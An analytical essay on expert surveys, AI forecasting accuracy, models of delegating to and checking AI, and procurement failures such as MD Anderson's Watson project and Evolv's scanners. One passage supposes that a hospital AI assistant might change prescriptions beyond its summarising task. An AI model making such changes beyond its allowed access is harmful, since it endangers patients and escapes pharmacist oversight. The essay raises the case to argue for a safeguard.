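If laypeople misjudge AI because they generalise from a few of its answers, an obvious remedy is to ask people who study it. Researchers have surveyed experts about what AI can do now, what it will do later, and whether they would trust it with important decisions. An expert who rates AI's abilities highly may still not trust it with those decisions. For example, a radiologist may think a program reads chest X-rays better than most colleagues do and expect it to improve, but refuse to let it work alone because nobody has settled who is liable for its mistakes.

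### Whether perception matches reality

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a panel of 24 researchers that worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. It also surveyed other AI researchers, and 475 replied, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). One question asked whether they agreed that "the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development". The panel's chapter on the subject, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, reports that 79% disagreed, including 32% who disagreed strongly.

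The item doesn't ask which way perception errs, so this result alone doesn't show that respondents think people overestimate AI. A researcher who thought the public underestimates AI should also have disagreed. The chapter describes respondents as finding the perception "overblown", which fits with 74% agreeing that hype drives the direction of research. But the questions were also slanted towards that reading. The chapter, chaired by Rodney Brooks, opens by asking how to challenge exaggerated claims, and the next survey item assumed that the mismatch was hindering research and asked only in what way.

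Only 36% of respondents chose to answer the questions on this theme. The 79% is therefore about 135 people, or 28% of everyone who took the survey. Researchers annoyed by hype also had more reason than others to choose the theme.

The item also lumps all of AI's capabilities together. The chapter itself criticises this habit, using a comparison from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil*. If a language had only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, lorries and nuclear submarines, almost nothing said about vehicles would be true of most of them. A hospital manager who cited the 79% as a reason to reject a particular X-ray program would be applying a result about AI in general to one specific tool.

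### Experts and the public on eight jobs

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, covers more specific questions. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October, and asked both groups whether today's AI would do eight things "better, worse or about the same as people whose job it is to" do them.

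| Task | Experts: AI better | Experts: AI worse | Public: AI better | Public: AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive someone somewhere | 51% | 26% | 19% | 37% |
| Provide customer service | 42% | 38% | 19% | 47% |
| Make a medical diagnosis | 41% | 31% | 26% | 33% |
| Decide who gets a loan | 41% | 31% | 19% | 39% |
| Write a news story | 33% | 47% | 19% | 41% |
| Decide who gets parole | 20% | 48% | 10% | 49% |
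| Make a hiring decision | 19% | 55% | 11% | 51% |
| Write a song | 16% | 62% | 14% | 43% |

Experts were more likely than the public to say AI was better on every task. They were also more likely to say it was worse at songs, news stories and hiring, so they were not simply more enthusiastic. Part of the difference is that far more of the public were unsure. On medical diagnosis, 26% of the public and 9% of experts gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, 46% of experts and 35% of the public thought AI was better, which narrows the gap from 15 percentage points to about 10.

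Pew did not test any AI system on these tasks, so its survey cannot show that the public underestimates AI's ability to diagnose. No single test could settle the question either, because "a medical diagnosis" covers too much. Even chest X-ray products vary widely in how many abnormal films they catch, so two experts could give opposite answers and both be right if one had the best product in mind and the other had the worst.

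Survey results also depend on who counts as an expert. Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 US-based authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, which ranged from major research meetings to a finance summit and a conference on government policy. About 13% took part. The published margin of error of 3.1 points accounts for chance but not for any difference between people who responded and people who didn't. Many respondents presumably knew a lot about machine learning and very little about diagnosing patients, or the reverse.

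### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts are easier to judge than opinions about the present because they can be checked against outcomes. On tests of language and mathematics, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well the best model would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts, but the actual score was 50.3%.

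The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, produced a similar result. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other fields, as well as superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that by 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. Specialists had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models later reached on three benchmarks, and 8.6% to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Across these four outcomes, the specialists' average was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%.

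Giving a low probability to something that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake. Of all the events to which a good forecaster gives 25%, a quarter should happen. But here all four did. If they had been independent, the specialists' figures would have implied a joint chance of

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. They were not independent, since the same advances in language models contributed to all of them, so the result is better evidence of one big surprise than of four.

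The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. This counts against the idea that experts are cautious about technology in general. Across all the scored questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. However, the institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas.

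### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. In 2016 they asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061. When they surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers had learned from recent progress or had returned to an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 median was 24 years away, within that range, but the 2016 median was 45 years away.

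Nobody can check those dates yet, but the surveys also covered smaller milestones. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in about 2060. The proofs that OpenAI published in autumn 2026 met that standard about 34 years early. The same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then. They had greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and overestimated its progress in folding laundry, even though they had presumably heard of this pattern, which Moravec described in 1988.

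The wording of a question can shift experts' forecasts by decades. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* and others when every *occupation* could be fully automated. The median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs that machines could do better, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought hard about the question. It adds that a specialist in one type of algorithm isn't necessarily good at forecasting trends across the whole field.

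### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to ask the same specialists for forecasts repeatedly. Between August and September that year, 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy think tanks, answered a wave of questions on science (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert in that wave gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

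OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about a year later. The 60% forecast covered 15 years. If the chance p was the same every year, then (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.4 and p is about 6%. Experts who expected progress to speed up would have put the chance for the first year even lower. The surveyed experts were right that a solution would probably come but badly wrong about when, which is most of what anyone planning a budget needs from a forecast.

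The panel's next test went the same way, at least at first. When a new survey wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the rise expected by December had appeared within three weeks. METR's better-known figures can't be used to finish scoring the forecast because they measure task length at 50% reliability.

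Even a careful survey can mislead people about what experts believe. The institute originally reported that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In fact, it had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why these are different. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The expected share is

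0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

so this expert should answer 36% while believing 23%. One panellist later admitted to having misread the question. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected, which is fair, since this was one question of 18. It was also one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and therefore among the likeliest to be quoted.

### When enthusiasts forecast

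People who expect fast progress might be expected to err the other way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. These were their median predictions for the end of 2025:

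| Measure | Level shown to forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

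The forecasters overestimated progress on the software benchmark and were almost exactly right about the mathematics. Even this group underestimated progress in cybersecurity and revenue. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the share who did.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that experts consistently underestimate AI and that organisations therefore base deployment decisions on forecasts that are too low. Experts have mostly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, but they overestimated its progress at doing laundry, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists was also too optimistic. Raising every expert forecast to correct for underestimation would therefore make some of them less accurate. The second claim needs evidence that organisations use such forecasts when they buy AI, which the forecasting records don't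 provide. A hospital choosing software this year, for example, mainly needs to know what that software can do now.

### Trusting AI with a decision

Pew Research Center asked whether AI would "ever get to a point where you would trust it" with important decisions. Among experts, 51% said yes and 33% said no, while only 13% of the public said yes. The question asks respondents to predict their own future trust and doesn't specify the decision, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the same experts would accept a machine's diagnosis today. Although experts were more likely than the public to say yes, 70% of them were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, slightly more than the 66% of the public who were.

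Military researchers have asked more precise questions. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and published the results in 2025. He used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers developed to find out which features of a product people care about. Participants judge descriptions of imaginary systems whose features the researcher varies at random. One description might combine human oversight with a high risk to civilians, and the next might have neither. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can isolate the effect of one by subtracting averages:

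effect of oversight = average trust with oversight − average trust without it

The other features balance out across the two groups. Officers don't have to explain their reasons, which they may not know or may not want to give.

Lushenko found that officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations, which is evidence that they do not simply like or dislike AI. The finding is weaker evidence of what they would do in a crisis, because the systems were imaginary and a wrong choice had no consequences. The officers were war college students, mostly senior and picked for promotion, and may not resemble the people who operate air-defence consoles. The conjoint experiment also cannot show whether their trust was calibrated, because an imaginary system has no error rate to compare it with.

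Surveys of doctors tend to mix trust with use. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,183 doctors in November 2024, and 66% said they used some form of AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. Only 12% used it to help with diagnosis, while writing notes and drafting discharge instructions were more common. Most of the doctors who used AI therefore did not use it for diagnosis. In the same survey, 35% were more excited than concerned about AI, and doctors ranked increased oversight as the regulatory step that would most raise their trust in it.

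### What people say and what they do

Some experiments have recorded both people's opinions of a machine's advice and how they used it. In 2021 Susanne Gaube, Harini Suresh and colleagues gave 265 doctors chest X-rays along with advice, some of it wrong. People had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some of the doctors that it came from AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but their scepticism did not protect them from the errors, because wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whatever its supposed source.

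The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' soldier-spotting experiment did roughly the opposite. Most rejected the computer aid, but few said they distrusted it. A manager who relied on a staff survey would have underestimated how much the radiologists relied on the system and overestimated how much the students did. Managers would do better to record how often staff accept the system's output and how often the accepted output is right.

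### What surveys can and cannot replace

Expert opinion can sometimes help a hospital that has no trial results. Radiologists who have used a product for a year on similar patients know things that its brochure leaves out, and their views could reasonably decide whether it deserves a trial. General surveys are much less useful for this, because the respondents have usually never seen the product. Pew's 41% is the share of people who agreed with a broad statement in 2024, not the probability that a given program outperforms the local radiologists.

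Surveys can document what people believe, which is often the evidence missing when someone alleges denial or hype. If a health service asked its doctors whether a program could identify normal X-rays, and then ran a silent trial, it could find out whether they had underestimated or overestimated the program. But the result would describe the doctors as a group, so it would not establish what the medical director believed when signing the contract.

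Forecasts are also useful for decisions that take years to have an effect, such as how many radiologists to train, because measuring today's software is not enough to make them. The tournament results suggest using the median of many forecasts, which was considerably more accurate than the typical individual forecast, and checking it against a simple extension of the trend.

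## How a wrong estimate of capability becomes a wrong delegation

A person with an AI tool can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it and accept the result unchecked. Their estimate of the tool's ability can change which option they choose. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a small misjudgement of the AI's ability can completely change what people do, but people can also delegate badly without misjudging the AI.

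### The worker's choice

A worker chooses two numbers between 0 and 1: the probability d of delegating a task to the AI, and the effort s to spend on checking the AI's answer. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task. The task can therefore succeed because the worker does it correctly, because the AI does, or because the worker catches the AI's error and then gets the task right. The probability of success is

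P = (1 − d)h + da + d(1 − a)qh

Here h is the probability that the worker succeeds alone, a is the probability that the AI does, and q is the chance that a check catches an error. More checking effort raises q, but each extra bit of effort helps less than the one before. The worker's expected cost is

C = (1 − d)m + d(v + (1 − a)qm)

where m is the cost of doing the task by hand and v is the cost of checking, which rises with s. The final term is the cost of redoing tasks after catching an error. Running the AI is treated as free.

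The worker and the institution value the result differently:

worker's utility = bP − l(1 − P) − C

institution's utility = BP − L(1 − P) − kC

The worker gains b from a success and loses l from a failure, while the institution gains B and loses L. The institution also bears a share k of the worker's cost of effort. In the paper's main example, a success instead of a failure is worth 14 to the worker (a gain of 8 and an avoided loss of 6) and 26 to the institution, and k is 30%. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%.

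### Why behaviour jumps

For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's utility is a straight line in d, so the worker does best by always delegating if the line slopes upwards and never delegating if it slopes downwards. A small change that reverses the slope therefore moves the worker from one extreme to the other.

A worker who cannot spot the AI's errors gains nothing by checking. Delegating lowers this worker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, a loss of 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, but saves the cost of doing the task by hand. If manual work costs 1.39, the worker will do everything by hand and succeed 75% of the time. An almost identical worker for whom it costs 1.41 will delegate everything and succeed 65% of the time.

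Whether a worker delegates also depends on a threshold in checking skill. If the cost of manual work is only 1, a worker whose checking skill is below about 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, works by hand. Just above that level, the worker delegates every task and checks hard enough to catch about 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate falls from 75% to about 74%, and the institution is a little worse off. A training course that made people slightly better at checking could therefore make results slightly worse, because it would lead them to delegate before they could check well enough.

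How sharp the jump is depends partly on the assumptions. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of d, some workers delegated only part of the time. Letting tasks vary in difficulty also smoothed the averages. Even if each doctor switched suddenly, a hospital department would probably shift gradually as one doctor after another crossed a threshold.

### Over-delegation without a false belief

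Suppose a worker counts the effort of manual work as a loss of 2, and cannot spot the AI's errors but knows exactly how accurate it is. Delegating without checking saves the worker 2 in effort and loses 1.4 in success, so the worker is 0.6 better off. The institution loses 26 × 0.10 = 2.6 in success and saves only 0.6 in effort, so it is 2.0 worse off. This happens because the institution loses more from each failure than the worker does, not because the worker has made a mistake.

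A better AI can also make the result worse. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who delegates without checking loses only 0.7 from the lower success rate, so someone who puts the effort of manual work at 1 switches to unchecked delegation. That person's success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the institution loses 1.0 per task. This happens even though everyone's expectations are correct, whereas in the work of Vafa and colleagues a stronger model did harm because people expected too much of it.

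Time pressure can also lead people to delegate without checking. When Huang and colleagues capped the time or attention available, some workers who would otherwise have worked by hand switched to unchecked delegation. They no longer had time for manual work, and they were not good enough at checking to make it worth the effort.

The paper is theoretical, and the researchers chose its numbers to make these effects visible. It covers one worker doing one task, and leaves out learning and the loss of skills. Its one exercise with real data fits the model to a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings in 44.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% when using the AI's output and 36.8% for the AI alone. To make the data fit, the researchers had to leave out cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI answer, because workers in the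 model can refuse to use the AI but never reject a correct answer after seeing it.

### Adding a false belief

A worker who misjudges the AI chooses d and s using the wrong value of a, but the results depend on the true value. Huang and colleagues kept the AI's true accuracy at 65% and compared workers who believed it was 70% or 60%. For a worker who cannot check, the overestimate lowers the manual cost at which delegation becomes attractive from 1.4 to 0.7, and the underestimate raises it to 2.1.

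Their formulas give the following results for three hypothetical workers. The numbers are the change in the institution's utility per task, compared with having no AI.

| Worker | Believes 65% (correct) | Believes 70% | Believes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work costs 2, cannot spot errors | Unchecked AI, −2.0 | Unchecked AI, −2.0 | By hand, 0 |
| Manual work costs 1, cannot spot errors | By hand, 0 | Unchecked AI, −2.3 | By hand, 0 |
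| Manual work costs 0.5, good at checking | Checked AI, +1.0 | Checked AI, +0.8 | By hand, 0 |

The overestimate does harm mainly by leading the second worker to use the AI for work they would otherwise have done by hand. The third worker still checks the AI's output, but less carefully. The underestimate prevents the first worker from delegating without checking, but it also prevents the third from using the AI well. This matches the paper's general finding that overestimation worsens results for a wider range of workers, while underestimation leads to more manual work and reduces both the gains and the losses from AI.

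Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which workers divide limited capacity among projects. If workers overrate the AI, they withdraw too much of their own effort, so making the system larger and better can reduce total output over some range. If they underrate it, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly. Underrating can even increase the firm's profit, because workers put more effort into each project.

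Both papers make hype look like the more dangerous error. That depends on how good the AI is.

### A doctor with a diagnostic tool

The numbers in this simpler example are illustrative. A failed diagnosis costs 200. A doctor working alone is right 90% of the time and spends effort worth 10, so the expected loss is 10 + 200 × 0.10 = 30. An AI tool with accuracy p costs nothing to run, so using it unchecked has an expected loss of 200(1 − p). A check costs 4 and catches 60% of the tool's errors, and the doctor then redoes those cases at the usual expected loss of 30. The expected loss with checking is

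4 + (1 − p)(0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 30) = 4 + 98(1 − p)

Working by hand is best if p is below 0.735, using AI and checking its output is best between 0.735 and 0.961, and using AI without checking is best above 0.961. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives the same three zones for readers of research papers, who can ignore a result, verify it or trust it. The middle zone disappears if checking costs too much, which in the doctor's case means more than 15.3.

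A false belief costs nothing unless it puts the doctor in the wrong zone. A doctor who thinks that a 90% accurate tool is only 80% accurate will still use it and check it, which is the right decision. Larger errors have these effects:

| True accuracy | Believed accuracy | What the doctor does | Extra expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | Works by hand | 16.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | Uses the AI unchecked | 6.2 |
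| 0.60 | 0.98 | Uses the AI unchecked | 50 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | Works by hand | 0 |

Underestimating the good tool does more than twice as much harm as overestimating it. With the bad tool, overestimating does great harm and underestimating does none, because the doctor is right not to use it, even if for slightly the wrong reason. If doctors who underestimate a tool always work by hand and those who overestimate it never check its output, both groups do equally badly when the tool is 85% accurate. Underestimating is the worse error only above that accuracy, so a hospital can't choose between a cautious policy and a bold one without measuring the tool.

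Refusing to use the tool can add at most 30 per case to the expected loss, because 30 is the whole expected loss of working by hand. Using a useless tool unchecked can bring the expected loss to 170 more than working by hand. This difference between the worst cases is a reason for caution with an untested tool, but it becomes a weaker reason as evidence comes in.

### The same behaviour from other causes

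The same loss can occur even when a doctor judges the AI's accuracy correctly. Suppose the tool is 90% accurate and the doctor knows it, but bears only a quarter of the loss from a failure, 50 instead of 200. Checking is then not worthwhile for the doctor if the tool is more than 81% accurate, so the doctor uses it unchecked. The extra loss is 6.2 per case, the same as for the doctor who believed the tool was 98% accurate.

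Doctors can also misjudge their own accuracy. A doctor who knows the tool is 90% accurate, but believes their own accuracy is 99% when it is really 90%, will work by hand. The extra loss is 16.2, the same as for the doctor who thought the tool was only 70% accurate. In either pair, the two doctors' usage logs would look the same.

Some losses also remain after beliefs are corrected. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by relying on AI too much or too little from the loss caused by people being unable to tell good signals from bad ones. With the 90% accurate tool, the best policy still has an expected loss of 13.8, of which 8 comes from errors that the check misses. Even a perfectly informed doctor would need a better check or a better tool to avoid that loss.

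### Why checking fades as AI improves

People have less reason to check a more accurate AI. A check that catches 60% of errors finds one error in about every 17 cases if the tool is right 90% of the time, but only one in about every 167 if it is right 99% of the time. If each check costs the worker 4 units and the only reward is for errors caught, the worker must be paid about 67 units per caught error to cover that cost at 90% accuracy, and about 667 at 99%.

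According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people consistently checking an AI's work rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

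An older field experiment offers some support. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs with help from AI. Recruiters given the better AI made less effort and were less accurate than those given the worse one.

In the doctor's case, everyone should want checking to stop once the tool is more than 96.1% accurate. The problem is when people stop earlier, either because they lose less from a failure than the institution does or because they overestimate the tool. Someone who believes a 90% accurate tool is 99% accurate sees as little reason to check it as they would if they were right, but faces ten times as many errors.

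### The decision to add a safeguard

So far, denial has cost at most the benefit of a tool that nobody used. It can cost far more when an organisation does use a system and underestimates what else it can do. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 each time the system runs and would prevent a loss of 10,000. It is worth having if the probability of that loss is greater than

5 / 10,000 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000.

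For example, a hospital might give an AI assistant access to its prescribing system so that it can summarise patients' medication. The hospital could add a block that stops the assistant from changing a prescription without a pharmacist's approval. A manager thinks there is a 1% chance that the assistant is able to make such a change, and a 2% chance that it would make a harmful one if it could. The combined probability is 0.02%, which gives an expected loss of 2. The block costs 5, so the manager decides against it. If a test had shown that the assistant could change prescriptions, the probability of a harmful change would have been 2% and the expected loss 200, or 40 times the cost of the block.

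The manager has removed a protection by underestimating the assistant. Hype can lead to the same decision. An enthusiast may know that the assistant can change prescriptions but believe that it never makes a mistake, and so also put the probability of harm below one in 2,000.

Denying that a system is capable does less harm if the organisation decides on safeguards separately from judging how useful the system is. A system that is right 60% of the time may be useless for diagnosis and still be able to delete a file. Even a 1% chance that it has a dangerous ability may be ample reason to restrict its access, though it is no reason to buy the system.

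Such small probabilities are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below one in 2,000, a hospital would need about 6,000 independent trials with no harmful events. A silent trial on a few hundred patients could show that the assistant writes good summaries, but could not justify leaving out the block. It is much easier to test whether the assistant can change a prescription at all, and one success is enough to prove the manager wrong.

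### Evidence that belief affects delegation

These calculations assume that people act on their estimate of the AI's accuracy. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this assumption in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* with 240 American adults, who could earn a bonus for good performance. Each participant worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about images, in varying order. For each one, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let an AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

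The AI was a simulation, with scripted answers that were right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% for images. The experiment produced 7,200 decisions. When participants' belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they would delegate the next question were about 20% higher. That is equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance of delegating to about 55%. A difference of 60 points would roughly triple the odds. After adjusting for belief about the AI, the analysis found that people who were more confident in their own ability delegated less.

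Biswas and colleagues conclude that people rely on AI mainly because of what they believe about it and not because of its actual performance. Their study supports the claim about belief better than the claim about performance. Within each task, the AI was equally accurate for everyone, so the link between belief and delegation can't simply reflect differences in accuracy. But each task had only one level of accuracy, so the effect of accuracy can't be separated from the effects of other differences between tasks. At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were about 3.2 times as high for images as for grammar, a gap equivalent to about 65 points of belief. Participants may have responded to the AI's record in ways that their stated beliefs did not capture, or they may have found grammar easier.

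Participants also held false beliefs for longer than they should have. After each answer, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, requires. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and is as sure of this as if they had already seen ten answers. One wrong answer should lower the estimate by about 6 percentage points, but a typical participant would have lowered it by about 3.

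Beliefs also seemed to carry over between tasks. Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one about 3 points higher, although the AI's accuracy had changed. This would matter for a hospital that uses one assistant both to write letters and to check drug doses. However, the effect almost disappeared when the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, so it may partly reflect some people's optimism about AI in every task.

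The simulation was simpler than most real work. Participants learned the right answer immediately, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out. Participants also could not check an answer after delegating the question, so the experiment tested only half of the choice that Huang and colleagues describe.

### When belief is not the problem

People can also underuse AI without underrating it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked participants to judge whether statements were true, using an AI's probability estimates. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better simply to follow it. They gave its estimates roughly the right weight but gave too much weight to their own judgement, so telling them that the AI was good would not have fixed this. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with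 earlier research, including work with radiologists, that attributed underuse to too little confidence in the AI.

Checking is harder to study than delegation because it needs a task in which a bad answer looks good. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave, using an AI agent. The data did not record who had left. Unless someone intervened, the agent invented that information from some of the data and then "predicted" it from the same data, which produced a meaningless accuracy score of about 90% or more. Eleven of the 15 participants who trained a model submitted work with this flaw.

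Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid work. Their trust in the AI had no clear relationship with the quality of the result, and their stated willingness to delegate only weakly predicted how much they actually delegated. The study had 20 participants, too few to confirm any explanation, but its results suggest that being able to check the work is of little use to people who don't check it. On average, the experts understood their finished work better than the novices understood theirs, but three of the eight experts showed no understanding of it. One of the three had handed everything to the agent and ran out of time before looking at the result.

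## How the two beliefs enter purchases

The people who delegate work to an AI system rarely chose it themselves. Someone else decided, often years earlier, what the organisation needed, which seller to believe, what to test, what to put in the contract and whether to renew it. Capability denial and capability hype can influence each of these decisions.

| Stage | How hype enters | How denial enters |
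|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | Managers pick a fashionable technology and then look for a use | Managers leave a problem off the list because they assume no machine can solve it |
| Judging claims | Buyers accept the seller's figures | Buyers dismiss good independent results |
| Testing | Buyers skip the test, or test only the easy part | Buyers see no point in running a test |
| Writing terms | The contract offers no way out if the product fails | The contract sets no limits on abilities that nobody expected |
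| Renewing | Buyers keep paying in the hope that the next version will work | Buyers apply an old verdict to a product that has improved |

Buyers also make these mistakes for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, such as a deadline or money they must spend by the end of the year.

### Watson's twelve extensions

MD Anderson's Watson project began in 2012, the year after Watson won *Jeopardy!*. The hospital wanted an "Oncology Expert Advisor" to analyse the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients and help doctors choose treatments and find suitable clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017).

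The University of Texas System, which includes the hospital, later audited the spending. IBM's first agreement was worth $2.4 million. MD Anderson extended it 12 times, by an average of about $3 million, until IBM's fees reached $39.2 million. Most of the rest of the $62.1 million went to the consultancy PwC. *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (The Cancer Letter, 2017) reported that the auditors found the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules.

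In 2014 the system's developers reported that it recommended the right standard treatment in about 83% of a set of leukaemia cases. Such recommendations would not have helped MD Anderson's specialists much, because they already knew the standard treatments.

The hospital never put the Advisor into use. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports that MD Anderson had moved to new patient-record software and nobody had adapted the Advisor to it, so it could not work with current patients' data. This part of the failure did not depend on Watson's ability, since a much better AI system would also have been useless without access to the records.

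The auditors reviewed purchasing procedures and gave no opinion on whether the system worked, so their findings don't show whether hype drove the spending. The university remained interested in the technology after the project ended. In Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, a spokeswoman said the university was looking for partners to help MD Anderson use the "potential of cognitive computing", and that IBM could apply. Her statement shows hope for the technology in general, which is weaker than a belief that Watson could do the job.

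Each extension was a chance to stop, but even a manager with a realistic view of Watson might have thought that another $3 million would finish a project that had already cost $30 million.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from everyday objects. Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, had praised the company since taking office in 2022. When the city began a 30-day trial of the scanners in the subway in July 2024, before there were any results, Adams said, "This is good technology", according to ABC News' *New York City turns to AI-powered scanners*.

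Police used AI weapons scanners on 2,749 passengers at 20 New York subway stations and got 118 false alarms, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools passengers may carry (Stars and Stripes, 2024). At most 12 of the 130 alarms, or 9%, were useful.

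The scanners may have found no guns because nobody was carrying one, so the result does not show that the scanners miss guns. If one passenger in 5,000 had a gun, a trial of this size would include about 0.5 guns on average. To measure detection, the police would have had to send officers through with guns. The trial did measure the false alarm rate, which was 4.3%, or about 43,000 false alarms per million passengers scanned. Police did not disclose how long each scan took or how many officers it needed, which any buyer would want to know.

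In late August, after the trial but before the city published these figures, Adams called the programme "very impressive", according to ArcaMax. But in October the police said they had not signed a contract with Evolv. Because the city had tested the scanners before committing to a purchase, it could still decline to buy them, regardless of the mayor's opinion.

By November 2024, many school districts had already bought weapons scanners from Evolv. Utica, in New York State, spent about $3.7 million on them, according to the BBC. That month the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, accused Evolv of deceiving customers by claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The complaint described a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. When staff made the scanner more sensitive,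 half of its alarms were false.

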